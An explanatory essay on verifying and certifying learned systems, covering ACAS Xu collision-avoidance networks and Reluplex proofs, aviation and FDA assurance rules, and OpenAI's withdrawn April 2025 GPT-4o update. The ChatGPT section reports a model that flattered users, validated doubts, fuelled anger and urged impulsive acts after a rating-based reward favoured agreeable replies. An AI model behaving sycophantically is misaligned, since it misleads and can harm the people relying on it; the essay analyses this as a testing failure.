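Unlike many AI researchers, makers of aircraft systems must first write down their goals as requirements and then show that the finished system meets them. This second step, called verification, is difficult for neural networks because nobody writes the weights that determine what they do. Engineers faced this problem in the 2010s, when they tried to replace a huge table of collision-avoidance advice with a set of small networks.

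### From a hazard to a line of code

Engineers start with the ways a system could cause harm. Suppose an uncrewed aircraft could fly into another aircraft, and the engineers decide that the system must give a warning whenever another aircraft is within 4,000 feet. They then divide this requirement among the system's parts. If the sensor can be wrong by up to 50 feet, the software has to give the warning at any measured distance of 4,050 feet or less. A programmer then writes a line of code that compares the measured distance with 4,050.

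Anyone who wonders why the number is 4,050 can trace it back to the software requirement, the sensor's error and the hazard. Each requirement is also linked to the code that implements it and the tests that check it. Testers run the line of code with distances of 4,049, 4,050 and 4,051 feet. They then test the whole program, the program with the sensor, and finally the aircraft.

The main standard for aircraft software is DO-178C, from the American standards body RTCA. Its European counterpart, EUROCAE, publishes the equivalent ED-12C. DO-178C lists what programmers have to show, for example that every requirement has tests and that the code does what the requirements ask, but doesn't tell them how to write the code. They have to show more when a failure could do more harm. The levels run from A, for software whose failure could be catastrophic, to E, for software whose failure would not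 affect safety.

At levels A to C, developers also measure how much of the code their tests have run. If a line has never run after they have tested every requirement, a test or a requirement is missing, or the line does something nobody asked for.

### A table too large for the aircraft

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for uncrewed aircraft, and a version of it flew successfully on a NASA aircraft in 2014. *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen, 2018) describes the part that advises an aircraft when to turn. It uses seven inputs: the distance and direction to the other aircraft, that aircraft's heading, the speeds of both aircraft, the time until they are no longer safely separated in height, and the previous advice. It can advise a left or right turn, either weak (1.5 degrees per second) or strong (3 degrees per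 second), or report that the aircraft is "clear of conflict".

The original system looks up its advice in a table. For each of 120 million combinations of inputs, the table has a score for each of the five possible pieces of advice, or 600 million numbers in all. Even after engineers shrank it by a factor of 180, it took up more than 2 gigabytes. They wanted it to take up less than 120 megabytes so it would run on the computers aircraft already carry, because certifying new hardware is slow and expensive.

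An optimisation program, rather than a person, calculated the scores in this table to avoid collisions without too many needless alerts. The table was therefore already less transparent than a line of code containing the number 4,050. But it has a fixed number of entries, and a computer can go through all of them.

Julian and colleagues trained a network to reproduce the table's scores. The usual squared error did not reliably show whether the network would give the same advice as the table. Suppose the table gives a left turn 10 and a right turn 9.8, where higher is better. A network that predicts 9.8 and 10 has a squared error of only 0.08 but turns the aircraft the wrong way, while one that predicts 10.5 and 9.3 has an error of 0.5 and turns it the right way. The researchers therefore increased the penalty for scoring the best advice too low or any other advice too high. With this change,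 the network matched the table's turning advice in 90 to 94 per cent of cases, up from 72 to 74 per cent.

The network took up 2.4 megabytes, about a thousandth of the table's size, but took 50 times as long as the table to produce advice. The researchers solved this by dividing the work among 45 smaller networks, one for each combination of the previous advice and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation. Each has five inputs, five outputs and about 11,000 weights, and the system runs only the one that matches the current situation.

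In 10 million simulated encounters, the first set of small networks led to a near collision in 1.85 of every 10,000 encounters, compared with 1.47 for the table. Part of the cause was a penalty for ending an alert while the aircraft were still on course to pass too close, which created a jump in the table's scores. Networks represent smooth changes more easily than jumps, and this jump made their predictions less accurate elsewhere too. The researchers removed the penalty from the training data and added it back afterwards with an ordinary formula. They also changed the training to allow for adjustments that the system makes to the scores during flight.

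These changes brought the figure down to 1.45. If every simulated encounter counts equally, that is about 20 fewer near collisions in 10 million encounters than with the table, a difference that could easily be chance. The final networks also gave fewer alerts but reversed the direction of a turn slightly more often, in 3.1 per cent of encounters compared with 2.7 per cent for the table.

### Proving a property for every possible input

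Ten million simulations cannot cover every case, because distance and speed can take any value within a range, and a network might give bad advice at some point between two that were tested. In *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017), a team that included Julian and Kochenderfer set out to prove that an earlier set of 45 networks, of much the same size, could not give bad advice in certain situations.

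One property to be proved was that the networks never advise "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is directly ahead. A program called a solver checks this by searching for a counterexample, here an input with an aircraft directly ahead for which a network advises "clear of conflict". If the solver proves that none exists, the property holds for every input in the range searched, including those nobody has tested.

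Katz and colleagues explain the method with a tiny network that has one input, x, and two hidden nodes. Each node applies a function called ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into zero. The output is

ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

For an x of 0.5, this is 0.5 + 0 = 0.5, and for −0.5, it is 0 + 0.5 = 0.5. Suppose the requirement is that the output never exceeds 1 for any x between −1 and 1. A solver can look for a violation in separate cases:

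- If x is positive, the output is x, so a violation would need an x above 1, which is outside the range.
- If x is negative, the output is −x, so a violation would need an x below −1, which is also outside the range.
- If x is zero, the output is zero.

Three lines of argument show that none of the infinitely many inputs causes a violation. The method works because the solver can treat a ReLU node as linear once the sign of the node's input is fixed.

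A large network has too many cases to check one by one. Each node can be in either of two states, so the 300 nodes in one of the ACAS Xu networks have 2³⁰⁰ combinations, a number with 91 digits. Reluplex avoids going through most of them by starting with a guess and repairing it. Suppose the question is whether any x from 0 to 1 gives the tiny network an output of at least 0.5. Reluplex starts with every value at zero. The output is too low, so Reluplex raises both it and the first node's output to 0.5. That node's input is still zero, which breaks the ReLU rule, so Reluplex raises the input to 0.5 as well. This makes x equal to 0.5, and the second node now receives −0.5 and correctly gives zero. All the values now satisfy the rules, so x = 0.5 is an answer, found without considering separate cases.

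Reluplex divides the problem into cases only when the same node keeps breaking the rule. It also tracks the range of each value. If a node's input must lie between 0.2 and 3, for example, the node can only be in its positive state. On the ACAS Xu networks, splitting about a tenth of the nodes into cases often settled all the others. In a trial of eight simpler questions, each with a four-hour limit, Reluplex answered every question within 93 seconds, while the best of the five general-purpose solvers answered three.

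### What held and what failed

Katz and colleagues tested ten properties of the networks, some of them on a single network and others on nearly all 45. These are seven of them:

| Property | Networks tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| With a distant and much slower aircraft, "clear of conflict" always scores better than a fixed limit | 45 | Proved for 41, ran out of time on 4 |
| In similar conditions, "clear of conflict" never gets the worst score | 36 | Proved for 1, false for 35 |
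| With an aircraft directly ahead, the advice is never "clear of conflict" (two versions) | 42 for each | Proved for all |
| With an aircraft nearby and approaching from the left, the advice is a strong right turn | 1 | Proved |
| With a large separation in height, the advice is never a strong turn | 1 | Ran out of time |
| With a large separation in height and previous advice of "weak left", the advice is "clear of conflict" or "weak left" | 1 | False |

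The other three properties, each checked on a single network, also held. The proofs for the first property took about 110 hours in total.

The last failure in the table was a real fault. The solver found an input for which the network's advice differed from that of the original collision-avoidance table, confirming a discrepancy also seen in simulations, and the researchers planned to retrain the network. The 35 failures of the second property occurred because the networks tend to repeat their previous advice, even when the other aircraft is far away. The researchers decided that this was acceptable and left the networks unchanged, because the fault was in the requirement. A solver can only check a network against the requirements people write down, which may include unnecessary ones or omit necessary ones.

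The researchers also tested whether small disturbances could change the advice. For one input, they proved that no change of up to 0.025 in its scaled values would alter the advice, but they found a change of at most 0.05 that did. They could prove a similar guarantee for all inputs at once only for small networks.

Reluplex used rounded arithmetic for speed, and Katz and colleagues acknowledge that their safeguards don't fully guarantee that the proofs are free of rounding errors. The proofs also cover only the networks. They don't show that the sensors are accurate, or that an aircraft following the advice will avoid a collision.

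Even so, the proofs show that people can establish facts about a network without understanding how it works. Katz and colleagues call the structure of large networks "incomprehensible to humans", and they did not decode these networks as Nanda and colleagues decoded the one that adds by angles. Even if a network relied on a concept nobody has named, a solver could still prove that the network never advises "clear of conflict" with an aircraft straight ahead.

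### How far such proofs have come

Later tools can handle much larger networks, but mostly for narrow questions, such as whether any tiny change to a given photograph would change its label. *Conv-Reluplex* (November 2026) extended the method to convolutional networks, which are common in image recognition. It still cites the ACAS Xu result as evidence that the approach could work for real networks.

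Qwen3.5-27B, the language model that edited its own weights, has about two million times as many weights as one of the ACAS Xu networks. Size is one obstacle to checking such a model with a solver. Another is that the requirement must be written as ranges of numbers. "Another aircraft is directly ahead" is easy to write as ranges of distance and angle, but there is no such translation for "the user is asking for medical advice" or "there is a runway in this picture".

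### Where the usual steps break down

*Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, who work for aircraft and equipment makers, describes several steps of conventional practice that no longer work for learned systems. One is writing requirements, because much of what a network should do is implicit in its training data. For ACAS Xu, the table served as a very long requirement that gave the right scores for all 120 million combinations of inputs. A network that finds runways in camera images has no such table. People can require it to find 99.9 per cent of runways, but no one can specify in pixels what a runway looks like, so the labelled photographs have to serve as that part of the requirement. If none of them shows a runway under snow, part of the requirement is missing, and nobody will notice the gap by reading the written part.

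Tracing code to requirements also fails, because no requirement explains why a weight in an ACAS Xu network is, say, 0.37. To speed up their original large network, Julian and colleagues removed connections with small weights a few at a time, retraining after each step. By the time 60 per cent were gone, the rate of wrong advice had doubled, and the changes in advice were scattered over the whole range of encounters. This shows how little any one weight has to do with any one situation. By contrast, changing 4,050 to 3,000 in the line of code would affect only the warning distance, and an engineer could predict how.

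Code coverage, the share of the code that tests have run, also becomes useless. Every input passes through the whole network, so a single test can achieve 100 per cent coverage, as Bezzecchi and colleagues point out. In ordinary software, low coverage can reveal a function that nobody asked for. A network may also contain such a function, but testers won't find it by measuring coverage.

The remaining check is to test the network on data it was not trained on. This check has a weakness called underspecification: the data do not determine which of several models training will produce. Suppose a model estimates an aircraft's height as a weighted sum of the readings from two altimeters. If the altimeters always give the same reading in the data, the weights (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.5, 0.5) all get perfect scores, both in training and on the test. If the second altimeter later fails at 10,000 feet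 and reads zero, the three models give heights of 10,000 feet, zero and 5,000 feet, respectively.

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, showed that this happens in real networks. In one experiment, they trained 50 image classifiers with the same design and data, changing only the random numbers used in training. The classifiers scored almost the same on the standard test, but their scores on distorted images, such as pixelated ones, varied much more. Better training may reduce the differences, but no test can distinguish models that differ only in situations it leaves out. The ACAS Xu networks largely avoid the problem because their training data covered the whole range of encounters, which is rarely possible for networks that take camera images as input.

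### What regulators ask for instead

In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) similarly says that the behaviour of a learned system may be hard to describe fully by passing requirements down from level to level. Its remedy is learning assurance, which shifts much of the checking from the finished code to the data and the training. Developers must show that they have found and corrected errors in the learning process and that the model meets its requirements, including on new inputs.

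For the runway detector, this would mean defining the conditions in which it will operate, such as weather and time of day, and showing that the photographs cover them. The developers would check the labels, set aside photographs for testing, and estimate how much worse the network might do on new ones. They would then test the network with noise and other disturbances, and confirm that the version on the aircraft's computer behaves like the one they trained. They also have to record how they made each version, so that an investigator could trace a fault to a batch of photographs or a training run, though not to a line of code.

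EASA also asks for explanations for both the engineers who check a system and the pilots who use it. Its 2024 guidance lists "limits to human comprehension of the ML application behaviour" among the challenges EASA's rules must address. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, developers who can't fully explain a model's internal logic have to add other safety measures.

EASA is much stricter about when a network may learn. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that it will at first accept only supervised learning that is complete before the system goes into use, and no machine learning in parts at levels A or B. The American regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), similarly distinguishes "learned" systems from "learning" ones and will begin with the former. A system that kept learning in flight would change its weights after engineers had tested them, so their evidence would be about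 a different model. By this standard, each of Composer's updates, made every five hours, would be a new product and need a fresh review of its evidence.

None of these European rules for machine learning was final in September 2026. EASA published its first proposed regulations in November 2025. The public comment period closed in March 2026, and Ryan (2026) reported in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that the agency had yet to publish its responses. A second proposal will apply the general rules to particular areas of aviation. In June 2026, EASA issued draft guidance covering reinforcement learning and more autonomous systems. A model that uses reinforcement learning can finish training on the ground and then fly with fixed weights.

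The industry's own standard, which a joint committee of EUROCAE and the American body SAE International has been writing since 2019, is late. SAE calls it ARP6983 and EUROCAE calls it ED-324. The committee's presentation to the FAA, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), reports about 1,800 comments in the first ballot and a plan to publish in June 2026. But the committee's web page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, still lists the standard as a draft, now due on 31 December 2026. The 2025 draft covers only supervised learning with fixed weights, at level C and below, and excludes systems that keep learning in use. A report on reinforcement learning is due in mid-2027.

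### Whether aviation needs new methods

The joint committee began from the view that existing standards are not enough. SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* was written to explain how and why they "cannot be reliably used" for AI. The case for this view is that the old evidence loses its meaning, because a single test can produce a coverage figure of 100 per cent. Anyone who doesn't know this could mistake the figure for strong evidence.

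The FAA leans towards the opposite view, that existing practices are mostly sufficient if developers apply them properly. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that it wants developers to use current processes except where these are clearly inadequate, and to settle new questions case by case. An early example is a small network from Collins Aerospace, Cofer's employer, that recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot. Collins documented the network's design, operating conditions, training data and test results, and the FAA agreed on how such evidence could satisfy the existing rules. The joint committee's 2025 presentation partly reflects this view, since it treats a deployed model as software that is either correct or not.

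The Collins example is only a mild test of existing discipline. The network is at level D, where DO-178C requires much less and developers don't have to measure coverage. It also replaces a conventional calculation, as the ACAS Xu networks replace a table, so engineers can check its answers against ones they already trust. Existing discipline covers much of what is needed in such cases. Checking ACAS Xu still required a new kind of solver, but the solver checked an ordinary written requirement.

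The argument for new methods is much stronger for a network that interprets camera images, because nobody can write the requirement and the data have to take its place. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) points out that EASA's new rules set objectives for developers but do not yet give regulatory guidance on the tools and methods for meeting them.

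### The two practices step by step

| Step | Conventional software | Learned network |
|---|---|---|
| Hazards | Engineers work out what could cause harm and how serious it would be | The same |
| Requirements | Written statements, such as a warning distance | Written statements plus data, such as labelled photographs or the ACAS Xu table |
| Division among parts | Each part of the program gets its own requirements | The network gets requirements as a whole, but its layers and weights do not |
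| Building | Programmers write the code | People choose the data, design and error measure, and training sets the weights |
| Traceability | From each line of code to a requirement | From each version of the model to its data and training run |
| Coverage | Code that no test runs points to a gap or an unwanted function | One test can run the whole network, so developers check whether the data cover the operating conditions |
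| Testing | Tests of each requirement, especially near its limits | Separate test data, disturbed inputs and unusual conditions |
| Proof | Follows the logic of the program | Possible for some properties, without explaining how the network works |
| Installation | Tests on the aircraft's computer | The same, plus evidence that the installed model behaves like the trained one |
| Use | The code stays fixed until engineers approve a change | The weights stay fixed until engineers approve a change, and the draft industry standard rules out learning in use |

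## The ChatGPT update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025

In aviation, a regulator helps decide whether a changed network is fit for use, but chatbot makers mostly decide this themselves. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT so flattering that the company withdrew the update within days. OpenAI then published two accounts of what had gone wrong, which describe in unusual detail how a company approves a change to a learned system.

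### From release to rollback

The update changed GPT-4o, the model most people were using in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, staff could see that the model was not behaving as they wanted. Late that night they changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation. This reduced much of the harm without changing the weights. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

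Sycophancy is the tendency to please people by flattering or agreeing with them. The updated model also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI acknowledged that this could raise concerns about mental health and emotional dependence. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

The update combined several changes meant to make better use of feedback, memory and newer data. One of them added a reward to the model's reinforcement learning, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. Such ratings can favour agreeable replies. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened its main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. Memory made the sycophancy worse in some cases, though OpenAI had no evidence that it did so generally.

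In its first account, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. Someone who hears that a poor business plan is brilliant may give a thumbs-up at once and regret the advice a year later. Both explanations are plausible, but neither account describes an experiment in which OpenAI removed the changes one at a time.

### What each check showed

OpenAI first ran offline evaluations, which are fixed sets of test questions on subjects such as mathematics, coding and chat. The results generally looked good, including those on behaviour.

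Experts at OpenAI also talked to the model, in what the company calls "vibe checks". Some of them said its behaviour felt slightly off. Nobody had specifically asked them to look for sycophancy, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style.

Separate safety tests could block a release, but they mostly covered harm by malicious users and answers on high-stakes subjects such as suicide, so a model that praised an ordinary person's bad idea could pass them.

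Finally, OpenAI gave the model to a small number of users in an A/B test, and they seemed to like it. But the measures in such tests include thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which the update had just turned into a training reward, so the trial had much the same weakness as Cursor's trial of Composer.

OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy. It had been discussing the risk in GPT-4o for a while, and its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance, but none of this work was yet part of the release process. The company's Model Spec, a document that sets out how its models should behave, already explicitly discouraged sycophancy. Makers of aircraft software have to link each requirement to its tests, and doing the same would have shown OpenAI that this requirement had no test.

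### Why the testers' unease did not stop the release

The update had scored well on tests and was popular in a trial, but a few experts had a poor impression of it. OpenAI released it because of the positive signals from users, and later called that decision "the wrong call".

The decision is easier to defend if testers often feel uneasy about updates that turn out well. Suppose one update in ten is bad, and testers object to 90 per cent of the bad ones and 30 per cent of the good ones. Out of 100 updates, they would object to 9 bad ones and 27 good ones, so only a quarter of their objections would be right. OpenAI has not said how often its testers raise false alarms.

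Even so, a one-in-four chance of a serious fault would justify a closer look. OpenAI could have delayed the release, asked the testers which replies bothered them, and written a test based on those replies. A short delay would have been a much smaller setback than abandoning the update, though OpenAI's account presents the choice as whether to withhold the update based only on what the testers said.

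### What OpenAI promised to change

In its second account, OpenAI said that it would:

- add tests for sycophancy to its release process
- treat problems such as deception, unreliability and poor personality as reasons to block a release, even when A/B tests look good
- give more weight to experts' hands-on testing
- let some volunteers try certain updates before release
- improve its offline evaluations and A/B tests, and test more thoroughly whether models follow the Model Spec
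- announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations

The first account also promised changes to training and system prompts, more weight for long-term satisfaction, and more control for users over ChatGPT's personality.

OpenAI's system card for GPT-5, an August 2025 report on the model's testing, includes results from a test for sycophancy. This shows that the company began measuring the problem, but not that a bad result would stop a release. It is very hard to judge from outside how much weight managers now give to a tester's unease.

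### Why the fault is hard to localise

OpenAI tests many small adjustments separately and then combines them into one model. It said that each of the April changes had looked beneficial on its own. Such changes can still do harm when combined.

Suppose a user asks about a bad business plan, and the main reward scores an honest reply 0.6 points higher than a flattering one. Each of three changes shifts the difference by 0.25 points in favour of flattery. With one change, the honest reply still leads by 0.35, and with two it leads by 0.1. With all three, the flattering reply leads by 0.15, so training makes flattery more likely. No single change is the sole cause, since removing any one would put the honest reply back in front.

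To find this out by experiment, engineers would have to train the model with different combinations of changes. Three changes have eight combinations, including no changes, and ten have 1,024. Faults in ordinary software can also depend on a combination of changes, but engineers can often undo one change and rerun the program within minutes. They can read the code that each change altered, whereas a new reward may slightly alter billions of weights.

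Engineers knew about this problem long before ChatGPT. In 2015, Sculley, Holt and colleagues drew on their experience at Google to describe it in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*. They called it entanglement and summed it up as "Changing Anything Changes Everything".

A model that predicts house prices shows what they meant. Two houses have one bathroom each. The first has 100 square metres and costs 300,000 dollars, and the second has 200 square metres and costs 400,000. If the model multiplies the area by a single weight, the smallest squared error comes from a weight of 2,200 dollars per square metre. If an engineer then retrains the model with only one change, adding the number of bathrooms as a second input, the best weights are 200,000 dollars per bathroom and 1,000 per square metre, which is less than half the earlier weight for area.

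Sculley and colleagues applied the principle to inputs, training settings and the choice of data. They also warned that teams under deadline pressure sometimes test a group of new inputs together and adopt them all, including some that add little. They advised regularly removing each input in turn and measuring the effect. This takes much less computation for a small model than for one like GPT-4o, and it could mislead in the example of the three rewards, where removing any one seems to solve the whole problem.

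Amershi, Begel and colleagues (2019), in *Software Engineering for Machine Learning*, found the same difficulty at Microsoft, where they interviewed 14 people, mostly in senior roles, and surveyed 551. They reported that improving one model can make a whole product worse, because the other parts have adapted to its old mistakes. For example, a speech recogniser might always write "for pizzas" when a customer says "four pizzas", and the ordering program might have learned to treat "for" as the number four. If an update makes the recogniser write "4 pizzas", orders could start to fail.

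Evaluating and releasing new versions of models ranked fourth in a list of challenges among the most experienced people in the survey, but 15th among the least experienced. Amershi and colleagues think this is probably because experienced engineers get the harder work. Many of the teams they studied tested combinations of changes and had people inspect the errors, so neither precaution was new in 2025.

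### How teams test updates now

Informal testing, or "vibe checks", still appears to be common. *Results-Actionability Gap* (Van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 19 people who build products on language models, held between February and May 2025, around the time of OpenAI's failed update. It argues that vibe checks are a necessary response to unpredictable models and that teams should make them more systematic instead of abandoning them. OpenAI's case supports this view, because its testers' vibe checks were the only checks that hinted at the problem.

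Many of those interviewed could collect test results but not use them to make improvements. If an office chatbot gives the wrong number of holidays, the fault may be in the instructions, the model, or a search program that fetched an old document. Most of these teams rent their models from other companies, so they have less access to the model than OpenAI has. Van der Maden and colleagues also cite a study by Nahar and colleagues at Microsoft, in which teams spent 76.6 per cent of their testing effort on manual tests, and only 36.3 per cent of the teams had proper ways to evaluate their products.

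Researchers are developing tools for comparing versions of a model. In a pilot of one such tool, *Alteron* (2026) ran four successive versions of a text classifier on the same test set to look for changes that standard scores can miss. In 81 comparisons, it found 16 cases where behaviour had worsened, 11 of them serious enough to block a release.

*Pay Only for Disagreement* (2026) proposes a way to make such comparisons cheaper. An old and a new model typically give the same answer to between 80 and 99.9 per cent of requests, and these requests cannot show which model is better. The quantity to estimate is

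change in error = new model's average error − old model's average error

Suppose two models answer 10,000 requests and differ on 500. If only the new model is wrong on 200 of these and only the old model is wrong on the other 300, the error rate changes by (200 − 300) ÷ 10,000, a fall of one percentage point. People can calculate this by checking only the 500 requests on which the models differ. But if the 200 new mistakes all concern medicine doses, the new model has a serious fault that can't be seen in the average. The method also suits classifiers better than chatbots, because two chatbots seldom give exactly the same reply.

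### Medical devices with changes approved in advance

Makers of medical devices in the United States have less freedom to set their own release rules. A significant change to an approved device normally requires a new application to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Since 2023, the FDA has approved predetermined change control plans for devices that use AI, which let a company make the changes described in its plan without applying again.

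The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) divides a plan into three parts, which the FDA's 2025 version keeps. The company describes a limited number of specific changes, explains how it will develop and test them, and assesses their benefits and risks. It must set the pass marks in advance and keep the test data separate from the training data. Where relevant, it tests the changes individually and together, and checks features it did not mean to change. If a change fails and the company cannot trace the failure to something outside the plan, it must record the failure and leave the change out.

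The company also compares each new version with both the original device and the version just before it. Suppose a plan allows a loss of up to 5 percentage points in accuracy, and two updates in a row each lose 4. Each would pass a comparison with the version before it, but together they would leave the device 8 points less accurate than the original.

One device with such a plan is Fibresolve, which analyses chest scans to help diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. The FDA authorised it in 2024. The second version also uses the patient's age, sex and lung capacity, and falls back on the first version if any of these are missing. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) tested both versions on the same 300 patients.

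| Measure | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the disease whom it identified | 41.0% | 44.6% |
| Patients without the disease whom it correctly ruled out | 86.6% | 88.0% |

The plan required evidence that neither figure had fallen by 10 points or more, and version 2 passed. The published percentages imply that the versions disagreed on ten patients and that version 2 was right about eight of them. This is reasonable evidence that the update did no great harm, but weak evidence that it helped. Several of the researchers work for the device's maker, and the 300 patients were the same ones used to test version 1. If the company keeps choosing updates that do well on these patients, the results will gradually become less informative about new patients.

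Few companies use these plans. *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2026) examined 794 AI devices that the FDA authorised between 2023 and 2025. Only 43 of them, or 5.4 per cent, had a plan (Eglovitch, 2026, *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*). By June 2026, the FDA had authorised more than 1,500 machine-learning devices, according to *AEGIS*, and their makers generally keep the models fixed after approval.

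The researchers could not identify what is hindering companies. One possible reason is that a plan covers only changes the company can foresee when it applies. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* says that foreseeing changes is often impossible for innovative devices.

### Whether an update voids earlier tests

A stricter view is that any change to a model's weights undoes its approval. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *In-Cell Learning*, argue that the main drawback of updating a released model is "loss of certification", not computing time. After an update, the old test reports and safety reviews would describe a different model, and the same would be true of an aircraft system that learned in flight.

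Companies often round weights to save space, and the researchers' remedy relies on this. If the stored values are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, a weight stored as 0.3 can move anywhere between 0.25 and 0.35 and still round to 0.3. The method trains new knowledge into these small movements and saves them in a separate file. Subtracting the movements restores the approved model exactly.

But the model that people use still includes the movements, and Liu and colleagues don't claim that the old test results apply to it, so the updated model still needs new tests. In one series of updates, the model's score on a common-sense reasoning test fell by 13.7 points. The method makes an update easy to withdraw, but OpenAI could already do that with a saved checkpoint.

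The old tests are still useful after an update. The company can run them again, as the Fibresolve study essentially did. The old results are also some guide to the new model's behaviour, particularly after a small change. But they can't prove that nothing important has changed, even when the company expects an update to be fairly subtle, as OpenAI did in April.

### Which faults came from machine learning

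The flattery in the April 2025 update was hard to catch partly because ChatGPT is a learned system. Nobody could have found the flattery by reading the weights, and changes that looked harmless separately could interact. Testing for it was also hard, because the line between encouragement and flattery depends on the person and the question. Fibresolve has a much easier task, with two possible answers and a diagnosis to check them against. ChatGPT answers questions on almost any subject, so an update meant to improve one kind of reply can affect many others.

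The decision to release the update was a more ordinary failure, involving choices that engineers in any field would question. OpenAI had a written requirement but no test for it, had not decided in advance what to do if experts and measurements disagreed, and relied on a trial whose measures overlapped with the training reward.

OpenAI had already named sycophancy in its rules and discussed the risk in this model, so it cannot easily defend the missing test as obvious only in hindsight. A plan like the FDA's could have required a sycophancy test and a pass mark before the trial began. It would have helped much less with a fault nobody had thought of. Failing to test for such a fault is easier to defend, because a chatbot can go wrong in thousands of ways and no company can test for them all.
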